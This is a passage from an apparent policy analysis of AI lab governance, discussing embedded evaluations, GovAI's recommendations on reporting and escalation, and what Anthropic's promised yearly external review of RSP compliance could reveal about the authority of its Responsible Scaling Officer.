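Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carried little weight in decisions. GovAI recommended detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear rules for escalating a concern. Evaluators would be much more useful to an RSO who had lost an argument with the chief executive if they had the right to take an urgent finding directly to the board. But GovAI's three priority areas were monitoring AI agents, the security controls on those agents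 and model alignment. An assessment could cover all three thoroughly without examining who has the right to approve a release.

### The yearly review of Anthropic's compliance

Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of its compliance with the RSP, which could provide more direct evidence about the authority of its safety staff. The Future of Life Institute called the review an improvement on earlier commitments. The institute's July entry on audits cites the promise but no completed review, and one panelist wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit".

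The reviewer will check only procedures, but could compare the dates when the chief executive and the RSO approved each Risk Report with the dates of launches and training decisions.

Such a review could also show which decisions Anthropic considers "relevant" enough to need the RSO's approval. If it listed the decisions the RSO had approved, outsiders could see whether Anthropic applied the rule to every major launch or only to a few. Outsiders would learn much less from a public statement that Anthropic "complied", because the company could comply with either a narrow or a broad reading of the rule.
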